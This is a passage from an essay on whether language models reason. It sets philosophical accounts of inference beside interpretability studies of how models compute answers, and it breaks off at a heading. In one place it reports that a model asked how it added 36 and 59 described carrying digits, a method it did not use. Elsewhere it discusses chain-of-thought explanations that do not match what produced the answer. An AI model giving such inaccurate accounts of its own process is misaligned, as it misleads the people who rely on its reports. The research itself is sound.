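The test also misleads when either of two reasons would be enough on its own. Someone may conclude on a Sunday that a shop is shut, both because its lights are off and because it never opens on Sundays. If we take away one reason, they will still believe it because of the other, so each reason seems to make no difference even though they relied on both. An investigator can deal with this by taking away both reasons and then restoring them one at a time. If the belief disappears when both are gone and returns when either is restored, each reason was hiding the other's effect.

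Even that will not always show which reason was at work on a given occasion. The mother in the earlier example knows of her son's alibi but believes he is innocent only because she could not bear the alternative. Another mother might have checked her son's alibi carefully and believe he is innocent because of it, but would have fallen back on wishful thinking if it had failed. Without the alibi, both mothers would still believe their sons were innocent. To tell them apart, we have to look at how each came to her belief, for instance whether the second mother was in doubt until she checked the alibi.

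Passing the test is not conclusive either. The woman in Brewer's benevolent hypnotist example would pass it without working anything out. Neta adds that a belief can lose its justification even when all the reasons for it remain. If an eminent statistician tells So-Hyun that her evidence does not support her conclusion, she should become less confident, although she has no new doubts about the evidence. Basing a belief on a reason therefore seems to involve relying on a connection between them, and philosophers disagree about what that reliance is.

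### What a debunking argument needs

A debunking argument uses the origin of a belief to show that we should not trust it. We can set one out for the man with a phobia who thinks that the dog next door is dangerous:

1. His fear of dogs caused him to believe that this dog is dangerous.
2. His fear would have caused this belief whether or not the dog was dangerous.
3. If a process would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that someone holds the belief is no evidence that it is true.

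Therefore the man's opinion is no evidence that the dog is dangerous.

The dog may still be dangerous. If a neighbour has seen it bite someone, that evidence is as good as it was before. C. S. Lewis made fun of people who explain why someone holds a belief without first showing that the belief is false, and named the habit "Bulverism" after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. He wrote that if someone has done their accounts and thinks they have a large bank balance, the only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check the sums.

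Premise 2 is easy to leave out, and the argument fails without it. Most people believe that the Earth is round because a teacher told them so. This is a good causal explanation, but it does not debunk the belief, because teachers would probably have said something else if astronomers had found that the Earth was flat.

The premise needs rewording for arithmetic, because it makes little sense to ask what someone would have believed if 47 + 38 had not been 85. We can ask instead whether the same process would have answered "85" to 47 + 39. A program that answers "85" to everything would have, but the program that carries digits and the one that looks up sums in a table would not. All three could produce their answers as next tokens, so we can't tell whether premise 2 is true just from knowing that a system predicts the next token.

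The table also shows that discrediting an answer is different from discrediting a reason. The table's answers are correct and vary with the question, so no debunking argument gives us grounds to distrust them, but it would be wrong to say that it reached 85 by carrying a 1. Discrediting a stated reason requires a different premise, that the process was insensitive to *that reason*. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness from the way a patient walks and then cite a blood test. The diagnosis is reliable, but if the doctor would have made it whatever the test showed, the blood test is probably not the real reason for it.

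A specific finding about a process can supply either premise. If a model gives the same answer after someone reverses the crucial fact in a problem, that is a good reason to distrust the answer. If someone alters a step in its chain of thought and the answer stays the same, that is some evidence that the model did not rely on that step, although it may have had another route to the answer, like the person who knew that it was Sunday. Researchers have run such tests on models, and the tests are necessary because a plausible explanation cannot replace them. Wang (2026) makes this point in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* about models that predict people's choices and attach convincing reasons to them. A model could do both without identifying what produced the choices.

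## What makes a step in thought an inference?

Premise 4 of the dismissal is that a system reasons only if reasons explain at least some of its outputs. Few philosophers would object to this, but philosophers disagree about what it takes for a reason to explain a thought. It is not enough for one thought to cause another. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes a depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, although he does not infer the second thought from the first.

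Davidson's climber, who loses his grip on the rope, shows something similar about action, though in his case the cause works indirectly, through his nerves. The depressive's thoughts suggest that even a direct causal connection isn't enough for inference, because the first can lead to the second with nothing in between.

Boghossian contrasts this with an ordinary inference. Someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and knows that if it did, the streets are wet. They conclude that the streets are wet. Here too, earlier thoughts cause a later one, so we need to know what this person does that the depressive does not.

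### The Taking Condition

Under Boghossian's Taking Condition, anyone who infers must take their premises to support their conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. In his view, the person with the shoes meets this condition, but the depressive does not take his having fun to be any evidence of suffering.

The idea comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, who thought that we infer when we accept something because we are "cognisant" of other truths that justify it. Boghossian loosens this to "taking", so that people still count as inferring when they start from false beliefs or reason badly. Frege's wording rules out bad inference, because nobody can be cognisant of a justification that does not exist.

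Boghossian's main argument for the condition is that reasoning is something a person does, with the aim of working out what follows from their beliefs, and not something that merely happens to them or that some part of their brain does. He also thinks the condition explains the difference between deductive and inductive inference. A scientist need not worry if she is told that her data make her conclusion likely but do not guarantee it, whereas a mathematician who is told the same about a proof should. Boghossian attributes this difference to how each of them takes the premises to support the conclusion.

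Boghossian's last argument is that some inferences seem impossible. Hardly anyone could infer Fermat's Last Theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic without a proof in between. He thinks this is because an ordinary person can't take the axioms to support the theorem until they have seen how the proof goes.

The condition applies only to conscious, voluntary reasoning. Boghossian sets aside the fast, automatic processes that psychologists call System 1, such as hearing a noise and turning towards it. A language model that does not meet the condition might therefore still do something like automatic human thinking.

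### What the Tortoise said to Achilles

The obvious way to understand taking is as a further belief, that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll showed what can go wrong with this in a short dialogue of 1895, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". It concerns an argument from geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
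- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles offers a statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as well, and Achilles adds it to the premises, but the Tortoise can now ask why it must accept Z given A, B and C. Achilles then needs a statement, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise can ask the same question again. By the end of the story Achilles has written down more than a thousand premises, and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

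If every step in reasoning needed a further judgment that the step was good, no inference would ever finish. At some point a thinker has to go from premises to conclusion without first reasoning about whether to. A rule or a habit takes them there, and a rule is not another premise. For example, when a program adds 47 and 38 by carrying digits, the instruction to carry determines what happens to the digits but is not one of the numbers being added.

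People also make inferences without checking each step. Someone who believes that it rained, and that the streets are wet if it rained, normally just concludes that the streets are wet. They could stop to ask whether this follows and decide that it does, but they would still have to get from that decision to the conclusion. So a language model may still be inferring when it goes from one step to the next without anything checking the step, as it sometimes does. But the depressive's thoughts also follow one another unchecked, so this does not show that the model's steps are inferences.

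Boghossian knows about the regress and looks for a kind of taking that avoids it. One proposal is that someone infers if their premises cause their conclusion and they would cite those premises if asked. He objects that citing the premises afterwards may be good evidence that they were the person's reasons, but cannot make them the person's reasons. The choice blindness experiments support his objection, since people readily gave reasons for choices they had not made. The proposal would also be a very easy test for a language model to pass, since it will usually produce reasons on request.

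He has more sympathy for the view that inferring is following a rule, such as modus ponens. A person who follows a rule seems to treat the circumstances it mentions as a reason for doing what it requires. But he finds a second regress here. Suppose someone's rule is to answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. To apply the rule, they have to recognise that such an email has arrived and infer that they should answer it now. If every inference consists in following a rule, and following a rule always takes an inference, nobody could ever infer anything or follow a rule.

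Boghossian rejects the suggestion that following a rule is just being disposed to act in line with it, because he thinks the rule is supposed to explain the disposition. He concludes that following a rule is a basic notion that we cannot analyse in other terms, and speculates that reasoning may therefore be as hard for naturalists to explain as consciousness.

This conclusion applies to neurons as much as to a model's computation, so a defender of the dismissal can't use it to single out systems that predict tokens.

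### The case against the condition

McHugh and Way (2016) argue in *Against the Taking Condition* that we should give up the condition. They insist that taking must be a real mental state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion and helps explain why the thinker draws it. Otherwise "taking" only names whatever distinguishes inference from mere causation.

If taking is a belief, the condition seems to demand too much of children and animals. Boghossian himself describes a boy, Luke, who sees his friend's bicycle leaning against a tree while playing hide-and-seek. Luke thinks his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so the friend must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but Luke may have no concept of one thing being evidence for another.

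It is also hard to see what would make the further belief rational. A detective who finds the butler's fingerprints on the weapon may believe they support the conclusion that he did it. She can't see this support the way she sees the fingerprints. She seems to have inferred it from something more general, such as that people usually leave fingerprints on the weapons they use. That inference would need a taking belief of its own, and so on.

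Some philosophers suggest that taking is an intuition, a way things seem to the thinker, and so needs no justification. McHugh and Way accept that this might stop the second problem. But an intuition about what supports what still requires the concept of support, and it is unclear how the intuition leads the thinker to the conclusion unless it acts as another premise.

They then respond to the arguments for the condition. They agree that reasoning has an aim, but think the aim is to find out what is true. Someone who works out that their keys must be in their bag, because they are in either the bag or the jacket and not in the jacket, wants to know where the keys are, not what their beliefs support. People can also reason without any view about whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely. Nobody can directly *take* the axioms to support Fermat's Last Theorem, and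 whatever explains this, perhaps a limit on how irrational we can be, may also explain why nobody can directly infer the theorem from them.

The most difficult argument for McHugh and Way concerns someone who reasons, "My horoscope promised me great things, so I will pass the test," while also judging that horoscopes are no guide to test results. Something is plainly wrong here. Defenders of the condition that inferring involves believing that the premises support the conclusion can say that the person has contradictory beliefs. McHugh and Way reply that the person's reasoning is irrational by the person's own standards, whether or not the beliefs contradict each other. They compare someone who believes something while also believing that there is no reason to believe it. This is just as strange, but the explanation can't be that every belief comes with another belief that there is a reason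 for it, because then having any belief would require having infinitely many.

They keep a weaker idea, that someone who infers *treats* the premises as supporting the conclusion. We can treat something as being a certain way without representing it as being that way. For example, someone who walks across a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough to hold them, even if they have never thought about its thickness.

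Defenders of the condition have replied in different ways. McHugh and Way replace it with an account on which the aim of getting fitting attitudes regulates reasoning. They hold that this explains what is wrong with reasoning in a way one believes to be bad, as in the horoscope case. *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough* (Hlobil 2018) argues that it does not explain this satisfactorily. *Inferential Seemings* argues that the conclusion's seeming to follow can itself be the taking. Markos Valaris proposes that we take our premises to support our conclusion *in* inferring it, without any earlier judgment. McHugh and Way note that Valaris then appears to give up half of the condition, since the taking no longer explains why the person draws the conclusion.

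Boghossian, too, concedes in later work that quick inferences like the one about the rain seem to involve no taking state, even in adults, who could have the relevant thoughts. He now treats taking as a tacit belief that can guide someone's thinking in the background and that they can state if challenged. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019), he still argues that we need an "intellectualist" account of inference.

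These replies make the condition more plausible by making taking less like a judgment, but that also makes it harder to be sure that a language model does no taking. The original condition seems too strong for all inference, though it may be right about reflective inference, in which someone considers whether a conclusion follows before accepting it. McHugh and Way do not deny that reflective inference exists.

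Others would drop the condition altogether. Wright (2012), an early commentator on Boghossian's paper, does so by comparing inference with rational action. A driver who brakes at a red light acts for a reason, and it would be odd to insist that she must first have judged the light to be a reason for braking. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think people gain by inference. On Smithies's view, it is enough that the conclusion depends causally on the premises in the right way and that the premises and conclusion are all states of the whole person. But we still need to say which way is right, since the depressive's second thought also depends causally on his first.

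### Rules without a rulebook

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose a more definite answer, which starts from evidence that people infer things without being aware of it.

In an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues, people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to notice it consciously. This made people readier to respond to q, the conclusion that follows by modus ponens. When the experimenters flashed q instead, people were no readier to respond to p, which does not follow. If the sentence had merely created an association between p and q, the effect should have worked in both directions.

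Another example is the student who goes through a humiliating initiation to join a fraternity and then likes it more than a student who had an easy initiation does. If only association were at work, the unpleasantness should have made him like the fraternity less. The usual explanation is that he believes he is not stupid, and that only a stupid person would go through so much for a mediocre group, so he concludes that the group must be excellent. He is probably unaware of this reasoning.

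Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish inference from association partly by what it takes to change them. If we learned that bananas are really red and that someone had been tricking us, we would stop inferring that a thing is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Learning this would not weaken an association between bananas and yellow, which fades only if we repeatedly encounter one without the other.

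They call the simplest kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from one thought, A, to another, B, is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

(i) A and B are made up of parts, as a sentence is made up of words.

(ii) The system has a built-in rule, and A's structure fits the "if" part of the rule while B's structure fits the "then" part.

(iii) Nothing else intervened to produce the step.

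The rule must be a logical one, meaning it depends on the structure of the thoughts and not on their subject matter. A system has the rule built in if, whenever it has a thought that fits the rule's "if" part, it then produces one that fits the "then" part, unless something at a lower level breaks down. The rule does not have to be one of the system's thoughts, so Carroll's regress never starts.

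Boghossian would object that this account describes a system that only conforms to a rule, not a thinker who follows one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that when a rule is built into a thinker, it explains why the thinker reaches the conclusion. Two thoughts linked only by association may happen to fit modus ponens, but the rule plays no part in producing the second thought. They think that a thinker with the rule built in implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion.

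They add a richer kind of inference to capture the difference endorsement makes. A logician who rejects modus ponens may still find herself reasoning from "apples are red" and "if something is red, it is coloured" to the conclusion that apples are coloured. This is a bare inferential transition. It would be a rich one if she were also willing to think "apples are red, *therefore* they are coloured". Neither kind has to be conscious.

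This account gives some support to Floridi and colleagues, who argue that because models rely on learned associations, they do not reason. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, association never amounts to inference. But they use "association" in a narrow technical sense, and learning from patterns of word co-occurrence does not show that a model has learned an association of this kind. If a model stops answering "yellow" once its prompt explains the trick about the bananas, that is some evidence that what it learned was not such an association.

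### From whales to mammals

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require an inference to follow a logical rule, which excludes many steps that look like reasoning. On their view, someone who moves from "this is a whale" to "this is a mammal" makes an inference only if they also have, and use, the thought that whales are mammals.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, offers a way to describe the difference between such steps. Some computations are content-specific, meaning that what the system does with an input depends on what that input is about. A network that classifies pictures learns to label some images "train" and others "cherry", and what it should do with pictures of trains has almost no bearing on what it should do with pictures of cherries. Other computations, which we can call content-independent, treat all their inputs according to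 a common principle. Modus ponens, for example, works the same way for rain and wet streets as for spacetimes and black holes.

Of the two programs for adding 47 and 38, the lookup table is content-specific in this sense and the carrying program is content-independent.

Shea's distinction concerns how a network gets from one pattern of activation that represents something to another. A defender of language models might point out that a network does the same arithmetic on every input, whatever the input is about. Shea accepts this but denies that it settles the matter. The lookup table also runs on a chip that treats all electrical signals alike, but it is still not a carrying program.

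Content-specific steps need a lot of training but are fast afterwards, and Shea thinks human thought combines them with steps that are not content-specific. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, he argues that going directly from whales to mammals is a good habit of thought, because it never leads from truth to falsehood in our world. It also differs from merely being reminded of mammals by whales, since someone with the habit will not apply it to "this is *not* a whale".

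The philosopher Robert Brandom treats steps like the one from smoke to fire as good inferences in their own right. In the same way, anyone who understands "east" and "west" can infer from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, without using a rule of logic. If Brandom is right, a model could go from smoke to fire without a procedure that applies regardless of content, and still be reasoning. Many sceptics would disagree, but they would need to argue that reasoning requires such a procedure.

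### A feeling that the step is reliable

Shea also thinks that accounts based only on the pattern of someone's thoughts leave out how it feels to follow an argument. In Michael Dummett's example, someone reading a mathematical proof understands every line but can't see why one of them follows from the lines before it. The reader could learn by drill to write down the next line every time and still not see why it follows.

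Shea suggests that the reader lacks a feeling of reliability. Psychologists have found that people have feelings about how well many of their mental processes are going. For example, people judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right can also say how confident they are, and their confidence is a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Infants and some animals also appear to keep track of their own uncertainty, without having a concept of it.

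Steps in reasoning may produce a similar feeling. Suppose that if a card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom, and we see that it is green at the top. It seems obvious that the bottom is red. Now suppose that if a card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom, and we see that it is not yellow at the bottom. It follows that the top is not blue, but most people find this less obvious. According to Shea, the first step produces a stronger feeling of reliability, largely because we have made steps like it so often without anything going wrong.

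The feeling affects how much we rely on a step and whether we stop to check it. It does not cause us to make the step, and we do not have to judge whether the feeling is correct before going on, so Carroll's regress does not arise. The feeling also does not require a concept of evidence, so a child can have it.

However, the evidence for a feeling about the step itself is indirect. Experiments on reasoning have mostly measured what psychologists call the feeling of rightness, which is about the conclusion and depends heavily on how plausible the conclusion is and how easily it came to mind. The feeling about the step is Shea's hypothesis, and he leaves open whether a step must have one to be an inference.

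A language model could have a signal that does the same job as the feeling of reliability without feeling anything. Shea identifies that feeling by what it does, so someone who adopts his account may count such a signal as enough for inference. But he also thinks of these feelings as conscious, and a sceptic could hold that they must be. The argument would then be about whether models are conscious, and next-token prediction would be irrelevant.

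### Animals and other reasoners without language

Hilary Kornblith, whom Shea discusses, thinks reasoning requires flexibility rather than any kind of reflection. An animal reasons if it can adapt its behaviour to new information and to its circumstances, instead of always responding to a stimulus the same way. This would explain why the *Sphex* wasp, which checks its burrow again each time someone moves its cricket, seems not to be reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that Kornblith counts too much as inference, including some of the automatic processing in early vision.

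In "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds" (2019), Cameron Buckner looks for the minimum required for rational inference. He argues that an animal without language can choose an action rationally by judging how closely its situation resembles a familiar kind. The animal may be unable to say what the resemblance consists in, but it must have some control over such judgments, and a sense of how certain it is can provide that control. In an experiment by Robert Hampton, monkeys could decline a memory test in exchange for a smaller but guaranteed reward. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on those they had to take, which suggests that they had some sense of when they remembered.

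If Buckner is right about animals, matching patterns can be a simple form of reasoning, so long as the animal or machine matches features that matter and can tell when the match is poor. A language model that meets these conditions could then reason even if, as sceptics often say, it only matches patterns.

### Being answerable for what one says

All these accounts look for inference inside the thinker, whereas Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), looks for it in a social practice. He compares a person who says "that's red" with a parrot trained to make the same sounds whenever it sees something red. The two may respond to exactly the same things. But the person, unlike the parrot, is committed to the thing's being coloured and not green, and other people can ask what entitles the person to call it red.

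On Brandom's view, to reason is to take part in this practice of giving and asking for reasons. Participants keep track of what they and others have committed themselves to, and they are open to criticism when they say things that conflict. Brandom accepts that animals and very young children do not reason in this sense.

It is unclear whether a language model could take part. Within a conversation, a model can give reasons when asked, and withdraw a statement if someone points out that it contradicts an earlier one. A sceptic will reply that the model only imitates people who hold themselves to what they have said. When an airline's chatbot misstates the refund policy, for instance, we expect the airline, not the chatbot, to answer for it. A defender may say that a junior employee can reason even if the company pays for their mistakes. On either view, we need to know more than how the text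 was produced.

### What a language model would need

The accounts make different demands on a model:

| Account | What an inference requires | What a language model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Taking Condition (Boghossian) | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws it because of that | A state, belonging to the model as a whole, that amounts to taking the premises to support the conclusion and that leads to the conclusion in the right way |
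| Treating as support (McHugh and Way) | The thinker treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, with an aim such as finding out what is true | An aim of this kind that governs its steps, but no thoughts about support |
| Causal dependence (Smithies) | The conclusion depends in the right way on the premises, and all are states of the whole thinker | States like beliefs that belong to the model as a whole, with the right dependence between them |
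| Bare inferential transitions (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | A built-in logical rule takes the thinker from one structured thought to another | Internal representations with parts, and a content-independent procedure that responds to how the parts are arranged |
| Feeling of reliability (Shea, who leaves open whether inference requires it) | A feeling tracks how reliable a step is and affects whether the thinker relies on it | A signal about the step, and not just about the answer, that affects what the model does next |
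| Flexibility (Kornblith) | The thinker adapts its responses to new information | Answers that change appropriately when the relevant facts change |
| Lowest bounds (Buckner) | The thinker judges similarity in a way that suits its environment, with some control over the judgment | Sensitivity to the similarities that matter, and to its own uncertainty |
| Commitments (Brandom) | The thinker can undertake commitments and answer for them | The ability to keep track of what its statements commit it to, and a standing that lets others hold it to them |

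Several of these requirements concern the model's internal computations, and researchers have looked for circuits that may meet some of them. On the account of bare inferential transitions, an inference is a certain kind of computation, so a complete causal explanation of a model's output should include any inference that helped produce it. Premise 3 would then be false of any model that performs such a computation. The Taking Condition is harder to apply, and whether an investigator could ever detect a taking is a separate question.

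People who study chains of thought have rarely said which of these standards they have in mind. Buckner raised this in *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML. Many researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the answer. Buckner argued that they mostly treat faithfulness as a pattern of inputs and outputs, and have made little attempt to define reasoning or to distinguish inference from other ways of reaching a decision. Philosophers have looked instead for internal connections between evidence and conclusion. Buckner thinks philosophers risk making inference too intellectual, but that engineers would still have practical reasons to consider their richer notion when designing new systems.

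The missing definition matters because an explanation can be faithful without describing an inference. If the lookup table printed "I found this sum in a list" beside each answer, its explanations would be faithful, but on most of these accounts it would not have inferred anything. The experienced doctor who recognises an illness from the patient's walk and then cites a blood test has given an unfaithful explanation, but may still have made a good inference.

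## Do models work answers out or match remembered patterns?

Under most of the less demanding accounts of inference, whether a model infers depends on how it gets its answers. Using a procedure that works the same way whatever the content, such as carrying digits in addition, would count as inference on some of these accounts, while retrieving remembered answers would count on hardly any. Models' successes and failures are some evidence of which they do, but that evidence is mixed.

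### Proofs, puzzles and believable conclusions

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

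Lean tests by fixed rules whether each step of a proof follows, so we can be sure that the hypothesis is true without knowing how Claude helped to prove it. Claude had not memorised the proof, since nobody had published one before. But a program could produce a new proof by proposing steps that resemble remembered ones, submitting each to a checker and keeping those that pass. The checker would then supply much of the logic.

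Models have also failed on problems that look trivial. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which researchers changed a detail of a familiar puzzle, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Someone who has only memorised the answer may still say "they weigh the same" when asked to compare a kilogram of metal with two kilograms of feathers. Models that could solve advanced mathematics problems have made mistakes on variations of this question. We would expect such mistakes from a system that matches a problem to the most similar one it remembers, though most of the experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may get these particular puzzles right.

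People make related mistakes. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is a bad argument, as we can see by replacing "roses" with "cats". But people accept bad arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable. They also find it easier to check a rule about underage drinkers than a rule with the same logical form about letters and numbers. Psychologists call these content effects.

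In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models. Millière and Buckner report that the models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one than when the two conflicted. The models also tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longest.

People reason even though they show content effects, so these effects don't rule out reasoning in a model. But people and models may make the same mistakes for different reasons. In people, associations may interfere with a procedure that works regardless of content, whereas a model might have only the associations.

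The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, but he was responding to small movements that his questioners made without realising it. He usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Researchers can similarly vary the questions they give a model, and they can also change what happens inside it.

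### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then remember the capital of Texas. But the model might only have learned that "Austin" tends to follow words like these.

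Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. It has 30 million units, called features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features affected which others as the network processed the sentence. This gave them a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by changing its activations.

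Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened the features for Texas, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing a group of features that promote naming a capital led the model to continue with something that was not a capital. The researchers then ran the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento".

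This is good evidence for an intermediate step. The sentence still mentioned Dallas, so if the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should have made no difference. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two steps.

Each step relies on specific facts, such as Austin being the capital of Texas, but the steps fit together in a more general way. The later part of the circuit produces the capital of whichever state the earlier part supplies. However, when the researchers substituted places that are not US states, they sometimes had to change the activations much more before the answer changed. The example combines a somewhat general two-step procedure with a shortcut.

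Floridi and colleagues claim that models do not perform abduction, the inference from an effect to a likely cause. A medical example from other researchers bears on this claim. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which one other symptom to ask her about. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt had not mentioned preeclampsia.

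Features for preeclampsia were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed them, the symptom the model was most likely to ask about changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder and bile duct disorders. Features for those disorders had also been active. The model's question therefore depended on an internal representation of a possible cause of the symptoms.

Floridi and colleagues could reply that the model merely associates these symptoms with preeclampsia. That may be true, especially in such a textbook case, but an experienced doctor may also recognise the condition by association. If the model uses a hypothesis about the cause to choose what to ask next, a sceptic needs to explain what else abduction requires.

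A model that generates text one token at a time can still prepare a later word in advance. The model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break and activating one for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word, but doing the same at later tokens had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

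Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published successful cases. Even in those cases, their diagrams leave out most of what the model computes. The experiments show that such mechanisms exist in a commercial model, but not how often it uses them.

### Adding without carrying

The same model adds 36 and 59 by a method unlike that of either program we compared earlier, the one that looks up whole sums or the one that carries digits. Some of its features respond to the rough size of the two numbers and activate a feature for sums near 92. Others respond to the last digits, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

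The last-digit step is a small lookup table, much like the single-digit sums that children learn by heart. At school we learn to get the tens digit by carrying a 1, but the model gets it from a rough estimate. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

The model uses parts of this method in many contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of costs. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

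The model can also use a sum as a step towards something else. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it computes 9 internally but answers 27, because other features indicate that it still has to multiply.

The model's method of addition is a patchwork of shortcuts, since it uses separate features for particular digits and ranges of numbers. But the same features work whether the numbers are years, minutes or dollars, so the method is much more general than remembering that "95" follows "36+59=".

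Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a larger patchwork in four other models: two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model short problems such as "226-68=" and replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a different problem, such as "21+17=". They counted a component as important if the replacement made the right answer less likely or the other problem's answer more likely. In the smaller Llama model, the circuit they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. They needed only about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total.

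Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. Several such rules apply to 226 − 68. Each raises the probability of 158 a little, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

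To check that the model's answers depended on the rules, the researchers disabled all the neurons that followed a given rule. The model had been getting about 95% of the problems right. Its accuracy fell by an average of 29% on problems that the rule covered, and usually by less on other problems. Several other rules support each answer, so disabling one should not make the model fail completely. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers disabled neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem than when they disabled the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

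The model's mistakes also fit this account. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the right answer less support in total. The researchers had expected too few rules to apply. A program that carries digits would not make mistakes for this reason.

These results are the best evidence that models solve arithmetic problems with shortcuts. But a collection of rules differs from a store of answers, because each rule covers many sums. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation.

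They also give a reason the result might not hold for every model. The four models read most of the numbers in these problems as single tokens. For example, Llama 3 has one token for each whole number up to 1,000. The school method requires separate digits, so a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might learn something closer to it.

### Following a chain of variables

The clearest evidence for content-independent computation comes from *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025), which studies a model trained from scratch. The model had 37.8 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it learned from 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 lines that set a letter equal to a digit or another letter, and a final line that named the letter whose value the model had to give. For example, if a program contains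 the lines "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", and the last line names w, the answer is 2. Finding the answer took up to four steps, and the programs also contained chains of assignments that were irrelevant to it.

The model learned in three stages. At first it learned only that the answer was a digit, and answered correctly about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, largely because it had learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to start near the top. Much later, its accuracy rose to more than 99.9% on programs it had not seen, regardless of the chain's length or where the answer appeared.

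To find out how the model did this, Wu and colleagues copied each program and changed the number at the start of the chain. They ran the model on both versions and transplanted activations from the copy's run into the original's. If the model then gave the copy's number, the transplanted activations must have contained the value on which the answer depended. By transplanting activations at different places, they could follow the value through successive layers as it moved from "k=2" to the line about j, and then to the line about w.

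The model also kept numbers and letters in separate parts of its activations. Transplanting only the number part changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and transplanting only the letter part did so 87% of the time. One component took part in both the second and third steps of a chain, so the model had not learned an entirely separate mechanism for each step.

This mechanism works the same way for any letters and digits. But the model also kept using its shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the earliest layers still moved the number straight to the end of the program. The model followed the chain only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer.

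So the finished model has both a general procedure and a shortcut, and we can't tell them apart from its nearly perfect score. Finding that a model uses a shortcut therefore doesn't show that it lacks a general procedure.

### All pilots are blond

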